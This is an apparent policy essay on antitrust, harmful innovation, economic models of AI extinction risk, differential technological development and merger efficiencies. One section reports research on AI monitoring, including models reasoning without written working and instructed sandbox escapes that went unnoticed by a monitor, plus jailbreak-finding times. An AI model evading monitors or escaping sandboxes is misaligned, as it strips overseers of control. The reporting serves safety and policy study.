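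A fair calculation of leaded petrol's benefit compares it with the next best fuel, not with a world without cars. General Motors knew that ethanol also prevented knocking. If ethanol would have worked almost as well, the benefit of adding lead was small.

Antitrust law probably helped leaded petrol to spread. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the lead additive, used a licensing system to keep wholesalers from cutting prices until the Supreme Court struck the system down in 1940. Cheaper leaded petrol was good for drivers, but it also put more lead in the air.

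### How the law rewards harmful inventions

Buccafusco and Weinstein ask whether an innovation is profitable for the innovator and its business clients, and whether it leaves society better off. Governments subsidize research because some inventions would benefit society but lose money. Nobody has a reason to develop an invention that would harm society and lose money, so it needs no policy, but a subsidy or patent can make it profitable.

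Suppose a harmful product costs 10 to develop. Without a patent, rivals would copy it and the inventor would earn only 6, so the inventor wouldn't develop it. With a patent, the inventor would earn 15 and go ahead. If the product does 20 of damage to other people, the patent has caused that damage.

US patent law does little to prevent this. It requires an invention to be useful, but according to Buccafusco and Weinstein, only impossible devices such as perpetual motion machines fail the test. Inventors can readily patent bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. *Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry* describes an imbalance in which patents let inventors collect part of the benefit their inventions bring to others but do little to make them pay for the harm.

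Tax breaks for research have a similar weakness, because companies choose the projects. Two of the main US incentives were expected to cost almost $100 billion between 2020 and 2024. Buccafusco and Weinstein would rely less on patents and more on grants and prizes, which let the government choose what to reward. They admit that grants have also paid for research that led to harmful drugs and chemicals.

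In their view, antitrust follows an "Inverse Precautionary Principle", encouraging innovation without regard to its risks. Their main example is Tyco, a monopolist accused of using a new product to exclude rivals. Tyco made monitors and sensors that measure the oxygen in a patient's blood. As its patent neared expiry and other companies prepared to sell cheaper sensors, Tyco moved much of the monitor's technology into a new, patented sensor. Hospitals sued, but in 2010 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Tyco, despite evidence that a new type of sensor was no more accurate and that doctors didn't find some of the new features very useful. The court refused to weigh the value of an improvement against the harm to competition.

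The innovation presumption protected the defendant here, though in merger cases it more often helps the government. But judges don't always accept a new product as an improvement worth protecting. In *New York v. Actavis* (2015), a drug company had replaced a twice-daily pill with a once-daily one as its patent ran out, and the Second Circuit distinguished significant innovations from minor reformulations.

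Buccafusco and Weinstein want courts to consider the quality of an innovation more often, including when competitors agree to limit harmful innovation. The 2023 draft of their article mentions such agreements but doesn't develop the idea. They say their proposals fit the consumer welfare standard. That seems right for products that harm their buyers, but it is harder to see how a test based on buyers' interests would count harm to people who don't buy the product.

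They also haven't shown that harmful innovations are common. In one illustration they assume that of 100 inventions, 25 improve society, 25 harm it by the same amount and 50 make no difference. On those numbers innovation would have no net benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that research repays its cost several times over. Their best data come from studies of new drugs, which found that between a quarter and a half were no better than existing treatments, or worse. That range includes drugs that are merely no better, which may waste money but aren't dangerous.

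### When should a society stop?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should use an AI that makes them much richer but might kill everyone. (He is not the Jones who estimated the returns to research with Summers.)

In his simplest model, consumption per person grows at rate g while the AI runs, and d is the yearly risk of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−dT). Let u(c) be the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c, with death counted as zero. The best T is the one that maximizes:

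e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI slightly longer brings extra consumption of g × c. Each unit of it is worth u′(c), the utility of one more unit of consumption. The cost is a risk d of losing u(c), everything that life is worth. People should stop when the two are equal:

d × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by d × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d

The left side, which Jones calls v(c), is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Economists often value the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is now roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The right side, g/d, is the ratio of the growth that the AI brings to the danger.

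Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, so that g/d = 10. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and v(c) rises by 0.1 a year:

6 + 0.1T = 10, so T = 40

If people survived the 40 years, they would be e⁴ ≈ 55 times richer. The chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent. On these assumptions, a one-in-three risk of extinction is worth taking.

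The result changes sharply if extra consumption loses its value faster. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, Jones's assumptions give u(c) = 7 − 1/c and v(c) = 7c − 1. The stopping rule becomes:

7c − 1 = 10, so c = 11/7 ≈ 1.57

The AI would run for only about 4.5 years, which would make people 57 percent richer and carry a total extinction risk of about 4 percent.

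If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/d falls to 5. That is less than the value of a year of life, which is already 6, so in both versions people should never start.

Jones says the 1 and 2 percent figures are "completely made up", and nobody can currently measure the risk well enough to say which is closer to the truth. He also simplifies by treating all the growth and danger as arriving at once, so T is better understood as the amount of AI use than as a date.

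In a second model, people face the extinction risk only once, when they adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. Jones calculates the largest risk worth accepting:

| What the AI brings | Risk aversion just above 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 percent growth and 200-year lives | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
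| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and 200-year lives | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little when risk aversion is 2. Utility is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, so it can never exceed 7. Today's utility is 6, so unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth would have brought people part of that gain anyway, which lowers the maximum to about one in fourteen.

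Longer lives make a bigger difference because they aren't subject to this limit. Someone who might gain a second century of life has reason to accept dangers they wouldn't accept for any amount of money. This is the best argument in Jones's paper for moving quickly, but it depends on the assumption that AI would halve the death rate.

Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. Counting that loss would usually lower the acceptable risk.

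The 2023 paper leaves out the possibility of making AI safer. Jones (2025) addresses this in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* by comparing AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI risk would be worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even for people who care only about those alive today. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find a case for large spending on safety, and in some of their scenarios people would prefer not to develop AI at all.

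A pause could also help if it gave people time to reduce the danger. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* adds the option of such a pause to Jones's model. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that pausing was the best choice for some values of the model's parameters.

### Waiting to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a less extreme danger. A new technology can spread through every sector of the economy but may turn out to have harmful uses, and some of the sectors using it then won't be able to return to the old technology. The longer the world goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming.

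In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will eventually happen. If one does happen, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one will ever happen has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

Let O and N be a sector's output with the old and new technologies, growing at rates g_O and g_N. The sector should switch when:

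N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output it would gain now. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck with the new technology. The term in brackets is the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's future output plus any amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. The damage is δ times the new technology's output, and ρ is the discount rate.

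Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4 percent, λ at 5 percent and η at one half. Suppose the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. After 20 years, the new technology produces about 13 percent more than the old one. That gain exceeds the expected loss in the safest sector (δ = 1), which is about 10 percent of the old technology's output, so that sector should switch. The most dangerous sector (δ = 5) should wait, because its expected loss is about 78 percent. The last sectors switch after roughly 43 years.

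If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, the last sectors should wait longer, about 59 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Waiting also gives up less relative to what is at stake, because most of the benefit lies far in the future. The safest sectors, however, should switch sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because the gain from switching grows faster.

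The case for delaying adoption of a new technology is strongest when the damage would exceed the benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman find that in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement should lead to faster adoption.

They also assume that people learn just as quickly whether or not they use the technology. Gans (2024) shows that this assumption matters a great deal. If people discover harms mainly through use, adopting the technology sooner can reveal problems earlier, which is especially useful if they can still withdraw it. A small trial could provide some of the same information with less risk, but it might miss harms that appear only when millions of people use a product.

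### When faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the rate of technological growth that minimizes the risk of extinction is typically above zero and may be high, which seems to contradict the case for delay. Their main reason is that the world already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and stopping progress would leave people living with them.

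Suppose existing technologies carry a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and protections that remove this risk would take 50 years to develop at today's pace. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 25 years and the chance would rise to 78 percent.

Growth may also help by making people richer. A society that has met most of its other needs will give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise at first and later fall. The same rise in the value of life leads people in Jones's model to stop. In the paper's first version, from 2020, Aschenbrenner described the present as a possible "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. He also warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research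 becomes less productive.

So far the example leaves out the danger of developing something new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the danger from existing technologies state risk, and the danger from new experiments transition risk. They explain, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, that running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total transition risk. Doubling the pace doubles the risk each year but halves the number of years. The total rises if hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, for instance by leaving less time for testing.

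Let s be the speed of progress, with today's speed as 1. Let a be the yearly state risk and b the yearly transition risk at today's speed. Suppose that doubling the speed quadruples the yearly transition risk. The accumulated risk over the period is then:

(50/s) × (a + bs²) = 50a/s + 50bs

This is smallest when s = √(a/b). Two worlds that are equally dangerous today can therefore need opposite policies:

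| State risk a year | Transition risk a year | Safest speed | Chance of survival at today's speed | Chance of survival at the safest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | Twice today's | 54% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 1% | Half today's | 54% | 61% |

If state risk were zero, experiments would be the only source of danger, and the safest speed would be zero. Jones assumes something close to this, as do Acemoglu and Lensman, since in their models extinction or disaster comes only from the new technology. So the disagreement depends mostly on whether people would be safe if they stopped experimenting, and then on how much more dangerous it is to hurry.

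Both conclusions could be right, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner are writing about faster progress in technology generally. In their 2024 version, they write that such an acceleration typically raises the total risk only if policy fails badly or the acceleration itself adds to the danger. Speeding up AI alone, by contrast, would reduce the total risk only if AI protected people from more danger than it added. For example, if AI would remove a 5 percent chance of extinction from other causes, that benefit would justify at most a 5 percent chance of extinction from AI.

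The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that general growth could be dangerous too, according to a reader's comment on a summary of the 2020 version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He thinks work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and benefits more from extra computing power. If so, a richer world might develop unsafe AI first, so the order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the overall speed.

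### Why companies choose a different speed

A company decides when to launch based on its own profits and losses. Suppose a launch would earn it $10 billion and has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing all 340 million Americans. That is an expected loss of 3,400 lives, or $34 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is at most $10 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. It would launch, even though the launch would be good for society only if other people gained more than $24 billion from it.

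In one version of Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector that would cause damage equal to five times its output bears a loss of only about 2.2 times its output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, the last companies adopt it after about 30 years, although waiting about 43 years would be best for society.

Companies in different sectors may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax equal to the expected harm that each company ignores would correct both the speed and the order, but officials would need to know the possible harm in every sector. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption, but it can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments could instead keep the technology out of the most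 dangerous sectors until it has a good safety record elsewhere.

Companies can also innovate too slowly, because they usually collect only part of the benefit of what they invent. The market develops a technology too slowly when the benefit to others that the company can't collect is larger than the harm to others that it doesn't pay for, and too fast when the harm is larger.

Competition gives companies another reason to hurry. A monopolist that feared a disaster could reduce the danger by waiting, but a laboratory that waited while its rivals went ahead might lose customers without making anyone safer.

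## What does differential technological development propose?

Differential technological development is a proposal to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that people have protection against a danger before they face it. This can mean speeding up the protective technology, delaying the dangerous one, or both. Antitrust law rarely prevents companies from speeding up protection. It conflicts with the proposal mainly when rival companies agree to a delay, or when a merger causes one.

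### From Bostrom to Buterin

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on disasters that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom thought nobody could reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban might be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because small violations do little harm. But if a single self-replicating machine could destroy the natural world, "even a single breach could be terminal". People have more influence over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over their order, so Bostrom wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

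In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostic tests, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom considered research neutral for security if it helped attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country did it and gained a lead over its enemies.

In 2002, Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive early, whereas many advocates now want it to arrive later. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help them build defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Someone can therefore accept differential technological development and still want AI sooner. Bostrom returned to the timing of AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which later writers often credit with the idea of differential development.

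Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, connects the proposal to Bostrom's conjecture that, as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability technology could provide. Sandberg looked at past attempts to restrict technologies, including American limits on exporting encryption and a 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, and found that none was completely effective. Bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority decides. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which makes it easier to restrict, but many people want it and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

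Even if every technology arrives eventually, the order can matter a great deal. Sandberg points out that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea for people who fund and regulate research. They considered calling it "responsible innovation sequencing" (*Differential technology development preprint on the concept*). Their model is clean energy, which reduces the harm from fossil fuels by replacing them. According to Sandberg, a co-author, the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price by about 89 percent (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

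Clean energy also shows that the approach can work after a harmful technology has spread. Sandbrink and colleagues made this point explicitly in the original abstract of *Differential technology development*. In that version they called their proposal a "principle", but by December 2023 they were calling it a "consideration" and adding that it doesn't replace other ways of governing innovation.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a related argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He is enthusiastic about technology in general, but writes that "not just magnitude but also direction matters", and that profit-maximizing companies won't automatically find the right direction. In *d/acc* (2025), he describes the resulting programme as decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

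Buterin's version is more compatible with antitrust than Bostrom's because of its decentralization. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports that in December 2026 he opposed a plan for a supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead in AI. An antitrust official would have other reasons to worry about such a lead. Despite the word "acceleration", Buterin doesn't rule out delay. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reports that he supports slowing the race to build AI data centres.

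### Four kinds of technology

Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish technologies that increase a risk from safety, defensive and substitute technologies, all of which reduce it.

| Kind | What it does | Example from biology | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Makes a harm more likely or more severe | Altering a virus so that it spreads more easily | A model that can break into hospital computers without expert help |
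| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Giving engineered organisms a different genetic code, so they can't pass genes to wild ones | Training a model not to pursue goals that would harm people |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | A vaccine against a whole class of viruses | A program that helps hospitals find and repair flaws in their software |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Vaccinating wild animals without using a virus that spreads by itself | A program that only reads medical scans, in place of a general model with access to a hospital's systems |

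Usually only the developer of a risky technology can change it, but anyone with enough money and skill can work on a defence.

Some technologies belong in more than one row, because their effects can depend as much on who has them as on when they arrive. A program that finds flaws in software protects a hospital if its staff use it to make repairs, but endangers the hospital if criminals use it first.

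A protection also has to be installed and used after it is invented. In the 1960s the US military began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that require a code. Sandberg notes that officers resented the locks, installation lagged for years, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

Sandberg's clearest example of the approach is encryption that would withstand quantum computers. Researchers began developing it before anyone had a quantum computer powerful enough to break existing codes, but organizations still have to install it. Zvi (2026) reports in *AI #197* that in December 2026, the government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid switch to the new encryption after what US agencies described as recent advances in cryptography.

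### How it differs from antitrust

Antitrust officials mostly look at how quickly innovation happens, while advocates of differential technological development look at which technologies arrive first. Suppose a dangerous model is two years away and a defence against it is three years away. If competition brings both forward by a year, people will still be unprotected for one year, but if it brings only the model forward, they will be unprotected for two. Officials would normally count the faster progress as good for consumers in both cases.

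The two approaches also differ in whose interests count. Under the consumer welfare standard, a model that subscribers like is a benefit to them, even if criminals use it to attack a hospital whose patients don't use the model. Differential technological development takes the patients into account too. Bostrom would add future generations, who have a stake in whether humanity survives.

Antitrust presumes that innovation in general benefits consumers, so courts don't have to decide which inventions are worth having. Differential technological development requires someone to judge which lines of research are dangerous and which are protective, and they may get it wrong. But a court that applies antitrust's presumption will make a mistake whenever a technology really is dangerous.

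Both approaches condemn companies that suppress protective research. The European Commission objected to the German carmakers' agreement on exhaust because buyers had lost the chance of a cleaner car. An advocate of differential technological development would object that everyone who lives near a road had to wait longer for cleaner air. They would disagree more about the other conduct in this table:

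| What companies do | Antitrust | Differential technological development |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals agree not to improve a protection | Harm | Harm |
| A merged company drops a safer product to protect its sales | Harm | Harm |
| One company abandons protective research by its own decision | Usually lawful | Harm |
| One company releases a dangerous model sooner | Usually welcome | Harm |
| Rivals agree to release a dangerous model later | Harm to competition | A gain if protection improves in the meantime |

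Most of the proposal doesn't depend on agreements between rivals. Sandbrink and colleagues address it to governments that fund research or regulate technology, to philanthropic funders, and to companies' social responsibility programmes. A government can pay for vaccines or require safety tests, and a laboratory can hold back its own model, without a deal between competitors. Advocates turn to such deals when they think governments will act too late and a company that waits alone will fall behind.

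### A year's delay in AI

Suppose a laboratory will finish a much more capable general model in one year, but researchers need three years to develop protection against it, including reliable ways to monitor the model and fixes for the software it could attack. Unless the model is delayed, people will be unprotected for two years.

In this example, the model brings benefits worth 30 in each year of use, and each year without protection causes expected harm of 50. The table adds these up until the end of year 4, when protection is ready in every case. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how much the outcome depends on what happens to safety research during the delay.

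| What happens | Model released | Protection ready | Time unprotected | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Year 1 | Year 3 | 2 years | 90 − 100 = −10 |
| One-year delay, and safety research continues | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year | 60 − 50 = +10 |
| One-year delay, and safety research halts for that year | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years | 60 − 100 = −40 |
| One-year delay, and researchers need to study the new model for two years | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years | 60 − 100 = −40 |

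If safety research continues during the delay, the delay halves the time without protection. If the research stops, perhaps because the laboratory has less revenue to pay for it, people wait an extra year for the model and then face the same danger for just as long.

The result is equally bad if existing models are too weak for researchers to learn what they need from them. The researchers finish the first year's work on time, but can't start the remaining two years' work until the new model exists. The laboratory could avoid this by building the model on schedule, letting researchers study it, and releasing it a year late. Protection would then be ready in year 3, and the total would again be +10. This assumes that the unreleased model does no harm, although it might be stolen or do damage during tests.

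In this example, a year's delay is worthwhile only if safety research keeps at least 60 percent of its normal pace. At 60 percent, the benefit is 0.6 × 50 = 30, which equals the value of the year's use that people give up. If the laboratory instead doubled the pace of safety research for that year by moving staff into it, protection would be ready when the model was, and the total would rise to +60.

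The delay also has to prevent enough harm to outweigh the benefits lost by waiting. If each unprotected year caused expected harm of only 20, an immediate release would be worth 90 − 40 = 50, while a year's delay with safety research continuing would be worth 60 − 20 = 40. People would be better off getting the model before the protection was ready.

### Is oversight keeping pace?

The example treats the work needed for protection as fixed, but a more capable model may also be harder to protect against. The best recent evidence concerns monitoring, in which developers commonly use one AI model to watch another and stop it before it does harm. The monitor can read the other model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) described monitoring this text as a promising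 but fragile way to catch misbehaviour, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has been following the problem. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* and predicted that oversight of AI would erode unless someone intervened. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

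The Chinese news site ifeng published some of AISI's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best of the models AISI had tested earlier solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. This ability leaves less written reasoning for a monitor to check.

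AISI also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45).

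These tests measure what models can do when told to, and give little evidence of how often they would do it otherwise. AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI's researchers also concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. They found that some of the changes developers make to improve models also make them better at reasoning without writing and at controlling what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easily a monitor could catch a model misbehaving.

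Some other protections have improved. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in the next. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, although the testers could still get past every system's safeguards. Companies have therefore become better at stopping customers from misusing some models, but it has become harder to notice when a model itself misbehaves.

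This is good evidence that capability is advancing faster than at least one important form of oversight. It is weaker evidence for a delay, which would help only if researchers used the time to find methods that work on more capable models. Developers could also choose designs that keep a model's reasoning readable, even when a less readable design would perform better. The legal scholar Christoph Winter argues in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize AI. A laboratory might hesitate to accept weaker performance if its competitors did not, because customers would notice the difference in performance more easily than the better oversight.

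### Objections

People are often bad at predicting what a technology will do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish research on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no important use for it. American engineers later used the research to design stealth aircraft. By the time a technology's harms are obvious, companies and customers may depend on it too much to change course easily.

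Sandberg replies that some predictions are much easier than others. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. This is partly true of language models, since better writing predictably makes scams more convincing. But Sandberg thinks the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, which have many unpredictable uses, both good and bad. This seriously limits its use for AI, where narrow judgements, such as whether a model can help someone attack a hospital, are more reliable than a judgement about AI as a whole.

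Safety research and capability research also overlap. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably prevents some accidents, but it also makes the model more useful and gives companies a reason to build the next one sooner. If a project brought protection forward by six months and a dangerous model forward by two, it would shorten the unprotected period by four months, but if the numbers were reversed, the project would lengthen that period by four months. Researchers rarely know these numbers in advance. The problem is smaller for defences outside the model, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which helps suppliers notice a customer trying to make a dangerous virus.

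A careful developer that waits may also lose its lead to a less careful one. Suppose a less careful rival in the earlier example would finish a similar model in a year and a half. If the careful laboratory waits until year 2, the rival will release first, and the wait will have delayed the first release by only six months.

Bostrom raised this problem in 2002, when he asked what a ban would achieve if "less scrupulous countries" went ahead anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He concludes that the world probably needs an international agreement,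 and he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate one. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid falling behind.

A second developer can also defeat a delay by mistake. Suppose ten laboratories could each build a dangerous model, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Sandberg points out that protective research benefits from the same arithmetic, because one willing funder may be enough. If ten funders each have a 30 percent chance of recognizing a good project, the chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. This is a strong reason to start by speeding up protection, which doesn't need everyone's cooperation.

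Delay might also make later progress more sudden. Suppose models normally improve by 10 points a year on some scale. If laboratories stop training new ones for two years but keep buying chips and finding better methods, they might jump 20 points as soon as the pause ends. People would have no chance to learn from a model 10 points better before encountering one 20 points better. Laboratories could reduce this danger by resuming in smaller steps, or by also buying chips more slowly during the pause, which is a reason to build data centres more slowly, as Buterin supports. But each laboratory would be tempted to skip a step, so the limits would have to continue after the pause.

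### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call for much more effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on controlling the models. They call resilience the most neglected defence and think it must become central. They think slowing down can provide "valuable time", but they criticize people who treat slower capability progress as the main way to keep society safe.

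Much of this fits within differential technological development, since a hospital that keeps secure backups is using a defensive technology. The backups help whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform institutions, which can be slower to change than technology. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but patients still wait years for clinical trials. They would look for ways to make the trials faster. Similar delays can limit protection against attacks, because a software fix does little good until hospitals install it.

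Resilience is most useful against harm that people can survive and repair. A hospital can restore its records after an attack, for example, but humanity could not recover from permanently losing control of AI. The case for delay is therefore strongest for irreversible dangers.

For other dangers, resilience can make a delay unnecessary. In the earlier example, if defences cut the expected harm of an unprotected year from 50 to 20, releasing the model immediately would be better than waiting a year. But the defences would have to be in place at release. If hospitals needed another year to install them, releasing the model on schedule would expose patients to the full expected harm of 50 during that year, and waiting would be better by 20.

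## Could slower AI development count as a benefit in merger review?

Slower development would probably not count as a benefit by itself. Officials in the United States and the European Union let merging companies argue that benefits make up for lost competition. But American officials exclude benefits that come from the loss of competition, and European officials would want AI subscribers to end up no worse off. Laboratories A and B would have a better chance arguing that merging would improve their safety research, though they would have to explain why they couldn't do that research together without merging.

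### Cognizable efficiencies

A cognizable efficiency is a benefit that American officials can weigh against a merger's harm to competition. In their 2010 guidelines, the Department of Justice and the FTC limited the term to benefits that are specific to the merger, that officials have verified, and that "do not arise from anticompetitive reductions in output or service". A benefit is specific to the merger if the companies would be unlikely to achieve it without merging or doing something just as harmful to competition. The companies also had to show that customers in the affected market would receive enough of the benefit to reverse the harm.

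The exclusion for reduced output keeps companies from counting savings that come at their customers' expense. A company that closes a factory to push up prices saves on wages and materials, but its customers pay more. Officials warned in 2010 that savings in research may likewise "result from anticompetitive reductions in innovative activities".

Under the 2023 guidelines, officials instead exclude benefits that result from "the anticompetitive worsening of terms for the merged firm's trading partners". *Procompetitive Effects of Mergers in the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) identifies this as the condition that changed most. Trading partners include customers, suppliers and employees. So if a merged laboratory paid researchers less because they had one fewer employer to choose from, it couldn't count the savings as a benefit.

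Officials also want evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' own predictions, and they refuse to credit benefits outside the affected market. A hospital patient who would be safer if A's model arrived later isn't A's customer, so that safety wouldn't count. The 2010 guidelines had a narrow exception for benefits in another market that officials couldn't separate from the affected one, but the patient doesn't buy protection from crime in any market.

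Even a benefit that meets every condition may not save a merger in court. In *FTC v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), the Supreme Court wrote that "possible economies cannot be used as a defense to illegality". Lower courts have considered evidence of such benefits anyway, as the Fifth Circuit did in Illumina's case.

### The EU's theory of benefit

The guidelines that the European Commission adopted in December 2026 are much more helpful to companies that claim benefits from a merger. EUbusiness reports that they include guidance on gains in innovation and investment that "may take longer to materialise". The April draft explains how officials would assess such claims, though the adopted text may differ.

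Under the draft, merging companies can answer the Commission's theory of harm with a "theory of benefit", which explains how their merger would improve competition for consumers. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness*, companies can present this theory before officials have found any harm, and must show that the benefit is more likely than not. The benefit must be verifiable, specific to the merger and good for consumers.

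Wolters Kluwer's *Efficiencies in the Draft EU Merger Guidelines* explains that the draft divides benefits into two kinds. Direct efficiencies come from combining the businesses, as when one factory can do the work of two. Dynamic efficiencies make the merged company more able or more willing to invest and innovate, for example because one company's technology improves the other's research.

Sustainability and resilience can count as part of a product's quality. Officials would ask how much consumers would pay for them. Consumers may value a product because they care about the environment, about interruptions in supply, or about "the impact of their individual consumption on others". AI safety fits best under the last reason, because some subscribers might pay more for a model that criminals find hard to misuse. The Commission seems to have had other benefits in mind. According to Law360's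 *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*, the EU's top competition official promised before the guidelines were final to clarify how environmental resilience could count in a deal's favor.

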